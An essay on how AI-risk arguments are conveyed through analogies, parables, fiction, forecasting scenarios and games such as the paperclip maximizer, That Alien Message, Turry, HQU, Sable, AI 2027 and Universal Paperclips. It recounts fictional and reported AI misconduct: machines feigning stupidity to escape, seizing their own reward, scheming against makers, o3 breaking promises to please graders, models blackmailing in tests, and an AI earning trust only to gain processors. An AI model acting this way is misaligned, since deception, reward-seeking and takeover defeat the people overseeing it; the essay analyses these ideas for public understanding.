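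The ant analogy also leaves out that people, unlike ants, might be able to switch off the thing that threatens them. In *Paperclip Maximizer vs Stamp Collector*, Panasenco considers a paperclip maximizer that sees even a tiny chance of losing a war with humanity. The Milky Way has over 100 billion stars, so the maximizer might prefer a deal in which people kept the Sun and gave up every other star. But people might later build another superintelligence, which could compete for the stars or destroy the first. Panasenco concludes that the maximizer should kill everyone as quickly as it can. Whether or not the calculation is right, this AI kills people because of what they might do, while a builder kills ants without considering them.

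Russell's gorilla comparison is about ability. As You On AI's *Stuart Russell* summarises it, the ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged about ten million years ago, humans became more intelligent, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks why we should expect to be better off with machines more intelligent than ourselves. In a clip from AI Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, he said more bluntly that it "doesn't take a genius to realize" that making something smarter than you might be a problem.

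An advantage of the gorilla comparison is that listeners can find it compelling without believing anything about strange goals. But most will imagine a goal for the AI anyway, probably a human one such as a wish to dominate. The comparison also ranks gorillas, humans and AI on a single scale of intelligence, although Russell himself rejects such a scale for machines. He points out that a search engine remembers very well but can't plan, while a chess program plans very well but can't remember. He doesn't expect AI to overtake humans at any single moment.

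Unlike gorillas, who had no say in what humans would be like, people have some say in what AI will be like. Gorillas also still exist, partly because some humans care about them. So the comparison shows at most that our fate would depend on what the machines wanted.

### Evolution and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to explain why developers might fail to give a machine the goal they intend. In their analogy, evolution stands for the developers and humans stand for the AI. Natural selection favored passing on genes, but it produced creatures that enjoy sex and sweet food rather than creatures preoccupied with copying their genes, because in the ancestral environment those tastes usually led to more surviving children. People later invented contraception, which let them have sex without having children, and they still use it even though biologists have worked out what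 selection favored.

Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly and slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside a network so that its outputs score better. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", also the heading of the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*. They expect an AI to acquire whatever wants happened to earn good scores in training, and to satisfy them in ways nobody planned once it has more options. When the host of Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give us hope, he replied with this analogy.

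The evolution analogy corrects the impression genie stories give that the danger is an AI misunderstanding its makers. The AI may know exactly what its makers meant and still not care, just as people can know what evolution favoured without caring about it.

The most detailed attack on the evolution analogy comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating human jobs, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing the individual learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think learning within one lifetime is a closer match, and that its results are predictable. For example, a child raised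 where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely think so too. "You do get what you train for," they write. 80,000 Hours lists further critiques of the analogy by Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope.

This is a strong objection to using evolution as a guide to how precisely training can shape a mind. The comparison with a child is also imperfect, because children are born with brains that evolved to pick up the norms of those around them. Getting what you train for is only reassuring if you trained for the right thing. The late version of o3 favoured whatever it believed its grader rewarded, roughly as Barnett and colleagues should predict, and it broke its promises to do so.

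### Humans as the superintelligence

Yudkowsky wrote *That Alien Message* to answer people who say there is a limit to how much anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agrees, but thinks the limit is so far above anything humans achieve that it offers no comfort.

The story is set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as binary digits. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 digits, about a month and a half later. Physicists, statisticians and cryptographers spend the next decade studying the pattern, and many conclude that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later another picture arrives, then another, like frames of a very slow film. By the third frame, people have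 worked out much of the other world's physics.

After thousands of years, humanity realises that the figures in the film have tentacles and are trying to teach them the word "rock". The senders are not very intelligent, and they are apparently running our universe on a computer. Humanity pretends to be stupid too, learns the aliens' psychology, persuades them to provide an internet connection, and sends one gullible alien some vials to mix. The vials produce tiny machines that build better machines. By then, humans have spent half a billion years on the project, while only three days have passed for the aliens since they began the conversation.

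A takeover in three days no longer sounds absurd once you picture having half a billion years to prepare it, and few other explanations make speed so vivid. Yudkowsky goes further in his explicit moral, claiming that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. The story can't establish that, because Yudkowsky decided what the imaginary physicists would manage to infer, just as he decided that no alien would inspect the mail.

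The motive is the part of the story readers are most likely to misunderstand. They naturally side with the humans, who are clever, patient and shut in a box, so the escape needs no explanation. A reader who applies this to AI will imagine a prisoner who wants to be free, which is the human-like machine that Yudkowsky warns against elsewhere. Arthur Frost adapted the story as an animation in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the script. The animation describes the people as "a fair bit smarter" instead of giving an IQ figure, but it keeps humans in the machine's role.

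### How paperclips became a warning about wording

The paperclip maximizer has spread more widely than any of the other examples, and its moral changed as it spread. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* tells the popular version with two characters. John asks Mary, a superintelligent AI, for as many paperclips as she can get. She drains his bank account, opens factories, melts down the Eiffel Tower and kills everyone, because John never told her when to stop.

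In another version, John asks for ten paperclips and Mary makes mountains of them. He asks for a holiday in Bali and she makes more paperclips. His wording was fine, but some quirk of her design and training left her wanting paperclips whatever he asks for. Researchers call this inner misalignment, meaning that Mary has acquired a goal her makers didn't aim for. They use outer misalignment for cases where John fails to ask for what he meant. Careful wording can help only with outer misalignment.

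Most popular accounts tell the first version. Wheeler (2023), in *Human extinction from alignment problems*, draws the lesson that computers do what we tell them, not what we meant. An article reposted as CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* ends its account with "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, calls the story a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI. A review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Fourmilab describes an AI that a paperclip manufacturer installed to run its business. That reviewer at least says openly that he is setting aside the other problem by assuming that people can specify the machine's motivation and that it will stay faithful to it. An Economist article reposted by Innovation Toronto instead uses the paperclips to show that an AI need not have human-like motives.

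In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had drawn the wrong lesson from the paperclip scenario. He had meant an AI whose makers were aiming at something else and whose training happened to settle on paperclips. A forum user who had read widely on the subject started the thread *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* and described beginning "to question my own sanity", because the version Yudkowsky called mistaken appeared in Bostrom's book, in popular videos and nearly everywhere else. Another reader wondered why anyone trying to save the world would let almost everybody misunderstand his metaphor for a decade before objecting.

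It isn't clear that they misunderstood it. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom blames programmers who made a big mistake in designing the goal, which fits either version. In a message from that year, Yudkowsky makes a different point, that paperclips seem a stupid thing to want only because we judge them with our whole human morality. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, lists the example under "infrastructure profusion", meaning an AI that diverts most resources to infrastructure at our expense. In a later interview, Bostrom described a cartoon in which somebody designs an AI to operate a paperclip factory. Clara Collier points out in *More Was Possible* (2025) that in 2006 Yudkowsky still assumed programmers would craft AIs by hand, and expected the AIs' values to warp suddenly as they improved themselves. An unwanted goal could arise that way, but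 not quite in the way he and Soares now describe. Editors of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the paperclip maximizer seem to have had similar doubts. The edit history shows that they replaced "The originally intended lesson was" with a sentence saying that Yudkowsky "has since stated" what the lesson was.

Whatever he meant in 2003, the choice of object probably helped the wording version spread. Paperclips are a product, so the listener imagines a customer ordering them. Switching to stamps, as some videos do, doesn't help. Panasenco explains that a superintelligence needn't have sensible goals, but then dismisses one type of stamp collector, arguing that nobody would program such an "insane utility function" into an expensive system.

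By April 2023 the wiki's editors had renamed the entry "squiggle maximizer". The squiggles are tiny molecular shapes, which an AI with an imperfectly learned goal might find more easily satisfy that goal than anything people value. Since nobody would order squiggles, a listener has to ask where the goal came from. The paperclip factory story leaves out the answer, which is that the AI learned its goal imperfectly.

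Despite that gain, "squiggle maximizer" works much less well for a lay audience. People can picture a paperclip and retell the story in one sentence, but a molecular squiggle takes a paragraph to explain, and anyone who found paperclips silly will not take squiggles more seriously. The name also commits the speaker to the claim that a real superintelligence might want microscopic patterns, which needs its own argument. Both names keep the word "maximizer", which implies a machine that pursues one goal without limit. *Danger of suggestive terminology*, on the AI researcher Alex Turner's website, warns about labels like this and repeats an old complaint that programmers who name a piece of code "goal" or "understand" can fool themselves about what it does.

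The people debating this already know the subject. Nobody seems to have given the two versions to ordinary readers and asked them what the danger was, though the experiment would be inexpensive. Keeping the paperclips and adding "nobody had asked for any" might well convey the danger better than either name.

### The parables of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* after all these misunderstandings, and they began almost every chapter with a new parable. The best known is about intelligent aliens who care intensely about the exact number of stones in their nests. *IABIED misc discussion thread* quotes the passage that follows it, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most other species would not fill their homes with a large prime number of stones, even if they could arrange things as they liked. Similarly, they argue, most powerful AIs would not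 choose a future full of happy, free people, and predicting this is as easy as predicting that your next lottery ticket will lose. The reader first finds the aliens' obsession funny and then has to consider that our concern with human happiness might look similarly strange from outside.

A self-described layperson in the thread identified the weak point. The passage treats good goals as improbable because few of the possible goals are good for us, but developers don't pick goals at random. Most ways of assembling aluminium and wire produce something that can't fly, yet aircraft fly because engineers aim for the rare arrangements that do. A small target is easier to miss, but to show that developers *will* miss it, Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument that training is a bad way of aiming.

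Yudkowsky and Soares devote a chapter of their book to that argument. In it, Barnett and colleagues counted roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens observing Earth, more than 1,400 words about an invented company called Galvanic that trains an AI called Mink, and "effectively zero empirical research". They also criticize the book's online answer to people who hope that slow progress will give us time to adjust. There, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to enslaving young dragons, which will one day look at one another, nod, "and then roast you", however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

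Reviewers disagreed about how well the method works. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book review* calls the book the best long explanation of why everyone would die, and its explanations the "final form" of Yudkowsky's style for new audiences. Transformer's *Book Review* says the book should be a wake-up call but is a chore to read. Miller (2025), in *Book Review*, mocks the format by opening with a parable about an adventurer who finds a sealed brass vessel in a desert ruin. *Book review*, on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, gives better evidence of understanding, though only from one reader. The reviewer learned something that two decades of paperclip examples had mostly failed to teach, which is that researchers grow AI and can't craft it exactly, so they never quite know how it will turn out, however they train it.

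Collier, who takes the risk from superintelligence seriously, thinks the parables explain the wrong things. Yudkowsky and Soares's book spends whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want, but only two sentences of its introduction on the idea that AI will leap from far below human ability to far above it. Collier considers that leap essential to the claim that humanity gets only one try; Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on it. The book also likens optimistic engineers to alchemists proclaiming grand principles, but Collier points out that real alchemical texts are painfully specific and read more like lab notes. *Contra Collier on IABIED* found the review disappointing and preferred critics who had disputed the details without losing sight of the big picture.

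Nearly all these reviewers already knew the debate. Collier acknowledges this and says the book is for the "sane and happy majority" who haven't followed it. Collier "can't begin to guess" whether it will convince them.

### Whether a parable can replace evidence

Barnett and colleagues object more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares tell stories instead of giving evidence. They argue that if a theory makes predictions only about superintelligence and none about existing systems, nobody can test it until it is too late to matter. The book's online notes do list real incidents, including chatbots that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human vices and so count against the claim that AIs have alien motives. They compare suspecting that today's friendly AIs might be hiding something to suspecting a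 colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but they say nobody should think so without specific evidence.

A commenter on the same page defends reasoning without direct evidence, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that demonstrations in artificial settings are meant "just to show plausibility not prove it". The parables meet this standard, because one clear case of a capable mind that doesn't care about us, even a fictional one, is enough to refute somebody who thinks such a mind is impossible.

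That defence works for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what is possible, but not for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a prediction. Kraus, reviewing the book in Lawfare, admired its persuasive prose and listed the questions it leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The book's parable about stones in a nest doesn't help answer these questions.

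The critics rely on comparisons too. Besides the cookies and the child who disapproves of moneylending, Barnett and colleagues compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They argue that AI will likewise go through a long middle period in which people can find and fix problems. The two sides disagree about whether AI will resemble Microsoft in this way, so the comparison is no better as proof than the one with dragons.

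New evidence has moved at least one critic a little. Miller's main objection was that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want anything. When he republished *Book Review*, he added a note about an Anthropic report in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time after reading that a negative verdict would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when a positive verdict would bring the punishment. Miller took this as a sign that AIs might be starting to want things. If so, these models wanted to spare somebody from harm, a motive that none of the parables would have led a reader to expect.

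## Stories about what a superintelligence wants

A parable only has to show that a clever mind might not care about people, but a longer story has to show that mind making one choice after another. The writer must decide who describes the choices, how to word the goal and how much of the machine's thinking to show. Writers who knew the argument well made these decisions very differently in five works published between 2015 and 2025, and most of them found it hard to keep human feeling out.

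### Goals that fit in a sentence

Tim Urban's long explainer on his blog, Wait But Why (2015), includes a short story about a handwriting robot named Turry. Robotica, a company of 15 people, builds Turry to write marketing notes that look as if a person wrote them. The engineers give Turry a single goal, which is to write and test as many notes as possible, as quickly as possible, and keep finding ways to be more accurate and efficient. Every practice note reads "We love our customers." One ordinary workday everyone in the office dies, and by evening so has everyone else. Turry keeps writing, and mile-high stacks of notes eventually cover what is left of the Earth.

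Urban tells the story twice. First, an outside narrator reports what the engineers feel but never what Turry thinks, so readers aren't told why it kills people. Urban then lists the questions he expects readers to have, such as why Turry turned on us, and explains orthogonality and instrumental goals. He then retells the same events from Turry's side. Turry kills people for the same reasons as the paperclip maximizer, except that its goal is to produce notes instead of paperclips. Urban compares the killing to cutting your hair, taking antibiotics and making a salad. He says Turry never turned against anyone, because it had the same goal on the last day as on the first.

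This works well as teaching, since readers face the puzzle before they get the solution. But Urban kept feeling out of Turry's first appearance, and it comes back in the second. He calls the robot "she" throughout, and in the second appearance she "played dumb" and "played nice", and killing everybody is "just another mundane part of her Tuesday". Urban had already said that avoiding anthropomorphism would be a theme of the post, so he presumably expected readers to see the joke. A reader who misses it may picture an overeager junior employee, which is closer to the argument than a dictator.

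Urban conveys strangeness better without Turry. He asks readers to imagine holding a guinea pig with the mind of a tarantula, and then to imagine a spider far more intelligent than any person. Greater intelligence wouldn't give the spider any warmth.

The story's account of Turry's goal has aged badly. Turry learns from an automatic loop that photographs each note and rates it GOOD or BAD. Urban treats the ratings as practice and the typed sentence as the goal, because he assumes that an AI's motivation is whatever its makers programmed. Anyone writing after the experiments on o3 would wonder whether Turry had come to want GOOD ratings instead. Readers of the story can easily take away the same lesson about careful wording that many took from the paperclips.

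Face, the narrator of Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016), is one of several artificial minds that share a robot named Socrates. Her goal is to understand humans and win the adoration of all of them, according to shurain, in *Review of 'Crystal Society' on 'Goodreads'*. The other minds have their own goals, and one cares mainly about facts. A Goodreads reviewer compared the first half of the novel to *Inside Out*, the Pixar film about the emotions in a girl's head, with an AI in place of the girl.

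A narrator like this can show her reasoning at length. Face studies human jokes much as a biologist might study birdsong. She reasons that people enjoy harmless surprises and that a suitor who can keep supplying them is probably clever. Explaining a joke therefore spoils it by removing the surprise. She notes that the surprise would feel good if one were human. Readers get an intelligent account of laughter from an apparent outsider, which is hard to achieve with a human narrator.

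Face's goal makes the novel less useful for explaining extinction, though, because she needs living people to adore her and so can't be indifferent to whether they exist. She better illustrates the danger of an alien goal that looks like affection.

First-person narration also makes it almost impossible to avoid giving the narrator feelings. Face calls the fact-loving mind her brother and is scornful that he still thinks of the siblings as allies. The publisher's description of the sequel, *Crystal Mentality* (Harms, 2017), refers to "the humans whose love she craves", which makes something Face is trying to maximise sound like a hunger. Readers who spend more than 500 pages with a narrator will probably take her side, as readers of *That Alien Message* side with the humans in the box.

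### Goals that training leaves behind

In the three later works, the machine acquires its goal during training, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect real systems to do, rather than having someone type it in. This makes the motive harder to put into words.

The essayist Gwern Branwen's 2022 story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* takes its title from Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. A researcher at a fictional company called MoogleBook starts a training run and goes out to the bars. The omniscient narrator jokes constantly and cuts between the researcher's worries about a paper and the calculations of the model, called HQU.

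HQU's training software gives it a reward, a number that measures how well it did on each task. During the run, HQU forms a concept of itself and realises that the reward comes from another piece of software. It then reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy and notices that Clippy's situation is a lot like its own. HQU puts the chance that it is Clippy at only about 0.001%, but it expects that a Clippy in control of its own reward would collect far more than HQU has ever received. Even with such a small chance, HQU calculates that it can expect more reward by acting as Clippy.

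To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that behaving normally earns HQU 100 points for certain, while behaving like Clippy earns nothing unless HQU really is Clippy. If HQU puts the chance that it is Clippy at 0.001%, or one in 100,000, behaving like Clippy is better on average once Clippy's reward exceeds 10 million points. When HQU starts to favour behaving like Clippy, it treats its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy, and its estimate rises to 0.1%.

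This motive is unlike any ordinary villain's. HQU also knows that its makers intended something else, so the danger doesn't come from a misunderstanding. As Branwen writes, "HQU is not stupid—HQU just doesn’t care." The story anticipates the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues later measured in o3. Unlike Branwen, they left open whether a model seeks approval for its own sake.

The narrator gives much of HQU's reasoning, mostly as odds and payoffs. At two decisive moments, the narrator says in nearly the same words that HQU can't be 100.00% sure and that the rewards are huge, and HQU immediately makes a drastic choice. The repetition makes HQU's motive sound mechanical.

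Branwen uses the language of feeling mostly to make fun of it. Later versions of Clippy "pity" the first one for its stupidity. At one success, Clippy "simulates that it would internally smile in satisfaction", so the narrator suggests an emotion and withdraws it in the same phrase. Near the end, the narrator assures readers that the machine has no real thoughts, that it only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", and that its actions are fake too, then adds, "(The deaths, however, are real.)" This is the best reply in any of the five works to people who think a mere machine can't be dangerous, but many of them would give up on the first page because Branwen packs the story with machine-learning jargon and in-jokes.

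Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a much wider audience. The book's middle part follows Sable, an AI newly trained by a company called Galvanic. They tell the story from outside and never give Sable a goal that a reader could repeat to a friend. On the book's website, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* refers only to "strange and alien preferences". This fits their argument that nobody can say in advance what a trained AI will want, but it is also forgettable. People remember the paperclips and could easily remember Turry's notes, but this phrase gives them nothing to picture.

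Sable's thoughts are also hard to print because they aren't in words. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's guide to the video that 80,000 Hours made from the book, explains that Sable reasons in raw lists of numbers. Any English version of its thoughts is therefore a translation, and the translator has to choose among words that people invented to talk to one another. The video makers changed parts of the story to fit 40 minutes and to make Sable more like existing AI. Viewers can follow an AI that thinks in English more easily, but they can also more easily mistake it for a person.

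*AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, well-known blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues, falls between a story and a forecast. It is narrated like a month-by-month briefing on a leading American company called OpenBrain, its Chinese rival and a series of increasingly capable AIs, from Agent-1 to Agent-4. OpenBrain's researchers can't set an AI's goals directly, and they suspect that the idea of an AI's "true goals" is too simple.

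The scenario does describe Agent-4's character, after a brief apology for anthropomorphising. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and pushing AI research forward, and it regards everything else as an annoying constraint, much as a chief executive might regard regulations. The comparison is quick and clear, but it likens Agent-4 to a type of person readers already know and may already dislike.

The version in which the AIs win ends with a stranger, darkly comic image. The AIs keep some human-like creatures, bred to sit in offices all day looking at reports and enthusiastically approving of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. People once rewarded the system for work they approved of, and it ends up producing the approval itself. This may be the clearest picture in any of these works of a goal distorted by training.

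### Characters smarter than their authors

In the 1960s, Vernor Vinge ran into the difficulty of writing about a mind smarter than a human's. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory. As Olson's *Singularity* describes it, a computer has raised the chimp's intelligence to a human level, and the chimp mostly wants to read. Vinge then tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. John W. Campbell, the editor who had published the first story, rejected this one in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

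*Vinge's Law*, an entry on GreaterWrong, quotes Vinge's account of the exchange. He concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that they could also show a superman who had gone senile, as one television comedy had done.

Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls this reasoning silly, pointing out that Campbell printed stories about space travel and atomic bombs long before anybody achieved either. The objection is half right, because a writer could send characters to the Moon without knowing how to design the rocket if the plot needed only the journey. A writer can likewise say what a superintelligence wants and what happens once it succeeds, but can't supply the superhuman plan for getting it.

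Campbell's rule therefore applies to strategy much more than to motive. Urban could state Turry's motive in one sentence without superhuman intelligence. A reader can learn from Turry why a machine might kill people without hating them, and still find the means Urban gives it far-fetched. The story has then helped the reader understand the argument but given them little reason to think the risk is high.

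Writers can fake a character's intelligence up to a point, and *Vinge's Law* lists several methods that Yudkowsky has described. An author can plant something useful in an early chapter for the character to find later. The author also chooses which puzzles the character meets, and can make a clever-sounding idea work, though such ideas seldom work in real life. Speed is much easier to fake than depth because, as the science fiction writer Larry Niven observed, a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

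The five works use most of these tricks. Urban skips the decisive month and fills it in afterwards. Branwen relies heavily on speed, with headings that run from "1 Second" to "1 Century". Harms has his narrator puzzle over human jokes, which a human author already understands. Yudkowsky and Soares chose to keep Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as they could. This makes Sable's decisions easier to follow, but it may make a superintelligence look like an opponent that people could beat with a bit more care.

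Vinge told Strange Horizons that readers of hard science fiction can often see where an author has added something to keep the background intelligible. He did this himself in his *Zones of Thought* novels, in which minds think less well the closer they are to the centre of the galaxy.

The novelist Zachary Mason prefers to leave more unexplained. In *What Fiction Gets Wrong About AI* (FSG Work in Progress, 2017), he describes a mind that generations of scientists have wasted their careers trying to understand. They occasionally glimpse parts of its goals, but they share no frame of reference with it. His new book, *Fabrications*, has fifteen stories narrated by AIs. He told Literary Hub (*Zachary Mason on Writing In the Voice of AI*, 2026) that his AIs neither praise nor blame humanity, which is "just there", something they have to work with.

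That is a good description of indifference, perhaps more accurate than Turry's salad. But it doesn't teach the argument, so readers can feel that a mind is strange without being able to explain afterwards why it might be dangerous.

### What a plot needs

Most plots need an opponent who intends harm, a struggle whose result is in doubt and some hope of winning. All three are hard to include in a story that follows the argument about superintelligence, because the machine is indifferent to people and, if it is as capable as the argument assumes, there would be little struggle.

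Urban's story is short enough to work without a struggle. Humanity loses within a few lines, and no hero notices in time. A novelist would find it hard to hold readers that way for 500 pages. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending in which people keep control. They say that neither is a recommendation.

Storytelling favours disaster whether or not AI is dangerous. Educating Silicon's *My AI reading list* (2025) contains many more dystopias than utopias and attributes this largely to narrative necessity, since utopia is boring to write about. It cites Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as the exception. The number of frightening AI stories is therefore poor evidence that AI is dangerous. It isn't evidence that the danger is fictional either, but a listener who has seen many such stories may take an argument that AI is dangerous as just another one.

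The science fiction writer Charles Yu went further in commenting on *Universal Paperclips*, a computer game about the paperclip maximizer. He predicted that humans would not be the protagonists of a machine takeover and saw "no reason to think it will resemble a story at all" (quoted in 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*). If he is right, even Turry's tale is misleading, because a narrator is still there to describe the stacks of paper after the last person has died. Branwen seems to have felt this difficulty, ending his story with the headings "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" and no prose beneath them.

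A writer also can't control what readers connect a story with. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (October 2026), the novelist Charlie Jane Anders worries that any story about thinking machines now serves as advertising for AI companies, and complains that people keep asking how the AIs in her fiction comment on ChatGPT. She raised this with Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer and prominent critic of the AI industry. He replied that no writer can guarantee that readers will understand a story correctly, and suggested setting such stories in the distant future, an alternate past or another world so that they don't seem to be about present-day products.

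Scenario writers set their stories in the near future, inside companies that closely resemble real ones, because they hope readers will think about what ChatGPT's successors might do. The drawback is that readers will judge the fictional AI by the one on their phones.

### Eight steps at 80%

A story set in the near future has to be specific, and every specific event makes the whole story less likely. Take a scenario with eight steps, and suppose that each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all eight happen is

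*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17*

If a story has eight steps and a reader thinks each one is 80% likely given the steps before it, the reader should give the whole story only about a 17% chance. At 95% a step, the chance rises to 66%.

People tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail, even though adding events can't make it more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference, and they published the results the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would break off relations. The combination cannot be more likely than the break alone, because it includes the break. Yet the forecasters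 gave the combination an average probability of 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the break alone.

Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. A good scenario gives a reason for every step, so readers may grow more confident in it as steps are added, even though each one makes the whole scenario less likely.

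Scenario writers reply that they are illustrating one path out of many. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their scenario as "one of many possible futures" and say they made it concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Alexander's *Book review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the Sable story comes with suitable caveats about being only an example. Logically, they have a point, because the chance of a catastrophe is the total over every path that leads to one, which can be much higher than the chance of any single story coming true.

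How much higher the chance is depends on how often another event can replace a failed step. If this happens half the time, each stage has a 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 chance of succeeding, and the chance of getting through all eight rises from 17% to about 43%. If it always happened, the catastrophe would be certain.

But some steps have no replacement. If one of the eight has only a 50% chance and nothing can stand in for it, the total drops to about 24%, and it could not exceed 50% even if the other seven were certain. The motive is one of these steps, because every path to disaster in these stories requires an AI that wants something incompatible with human survival. Many different goals might qualify, but thinking of ten more ways for such an AI to win doesn't make companies any more likely to build one.

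*AI 2027* has two endings, which differ in how people respond to a misaligned AI, Agent-4. Neither shows a future in which training gave Agent-4 the goals its makers wanted. Barnett and colleagues criticize the use of stories in place of evidence, and the story of Sable has the same gap. It can show what would follow if an AI had alien preferences, but not why anyone should expect an AI to have them.

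Multiplying probabilities can also mislead sceptics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee for president. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplied to roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong enough to survive the sixth, and Silver's figures hardly allowed for that. Likewise, an AI capable enough to complete the early steps of a scenario would be more likely to complete the later ones. Anyone who ignores this can make a scenario look as improbable as they like by dividing it into enough stages.

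### What happened to the AI 2027 forecast

Few scenarios reach the audience that *AI 2027* did. According to COAI's *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), it drew nearly a million visits, and JD Vance, the US vice president, reportedly read it. *AI 2027* opens by predicting that superhuman AI will change the world more in the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that *AI 2027* won short-term media coverage but say that it "feels" unrealistic to the public. They blame people's poor grasp of exponential growth, because the plot depends on AIs that speed up the building of better AIs. The conjunction fallacy would suggest nearly the reverse, that the added detail makes the story seem more likely. Both could be true if extra detail helps only when readers already find each detail believable. Trippenbach and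 colleagues rely on general research about how people misjudge growth, not on tests with readers of *AI 2027*.

The title has also caused confusion. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that they did not know exactly when companies would build AI with human-level general ability. When they published, 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, but their medians were somewhat later. A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event is more likely than not to come after 2029.

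COAI reports that by the middle of 2025 Kokotajlo's own median forecast had already moved to around 2030. It also reports that he gave roughly even odds that an early milestone in the plot, an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, would not arrive by the end of 2027. A later date doesn't change the story's account of Agent-4's motives.

COAI argues that some of the trouble in the scenario has arrived early. In the scenario, an AI called Agent-4 schemes against its makers in September 2027. COAI compares this with tests, carried out by February 2026, in which models resorted to blackmail. Researchers designed those tests to provoke bad behaviour, and blackmailing an invented executive is far less serious than what Agent-4 does. The comparison can still help communicators show that a machine can act against people without any of the feelings a human blackmailer would have.

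AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also revises the story. OpenBrain no longer dominates the American race, and two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind. The team thought this was closer to how the industry looked at the start of 2026. They also reconsidered the part of the slowdown ending in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Writing a second path is a better answer to the conjunction problem than saying that other paths exist, because readers can compare the two. Readers would learn more if the team changed one assumption at a time, and still more from a version in which Agent-4 wants something else.

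## Games and simulations that put people in the machine's place

In a game, players can make the kind of choices that readers of *AI 2027* watch Agent-4 make. A player who wants a high score soon works out why more money, material and computing power would help, and can see without being told that a machine might want them for the same reason. A game might therefore teach the motive better than a story does, but hardly anyone has measured whether players come away more worried about real AI.

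### From one button to the whole Earth

Frank Lantz, a game designer who teaches at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips* in October 2017. It runs in a web browser and consists almost entirely of text, buttons and numbers. The player takes the role of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. *50 Years of Text Games* puts the audience at two million people, roughly twice the number of visits to *AI 2027*.

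The player starts with no paperclips and a button that makes one. Each click uses an inch of wire. The player sets a price, sells the clips and spends the money on more wire. After a hundred clips, the player can buy machines that make clips without clicking. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) compares this opening to *Lemonade Stand*, a 1979 computer game about running a child's drinks stall. Although nothing sinister has happened, the player already wants money, as almost anyone who had to make a great many of anything would.

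At 2,000 clips the machine becomes able to improve itself, but only as far as people trust it. The player earns trust by doing good. According to the project list reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games, curing male baldness earns 20 points of trust and achieving world peace earns 12. The player can also cure cancer and stop global warming without caring about either, because in the game they are useful only for getting more processors. Bostrom warned that a machine might cooperate with people only as long as cooperation served its goals, and the player does the same here, probably without feeling treacherous.

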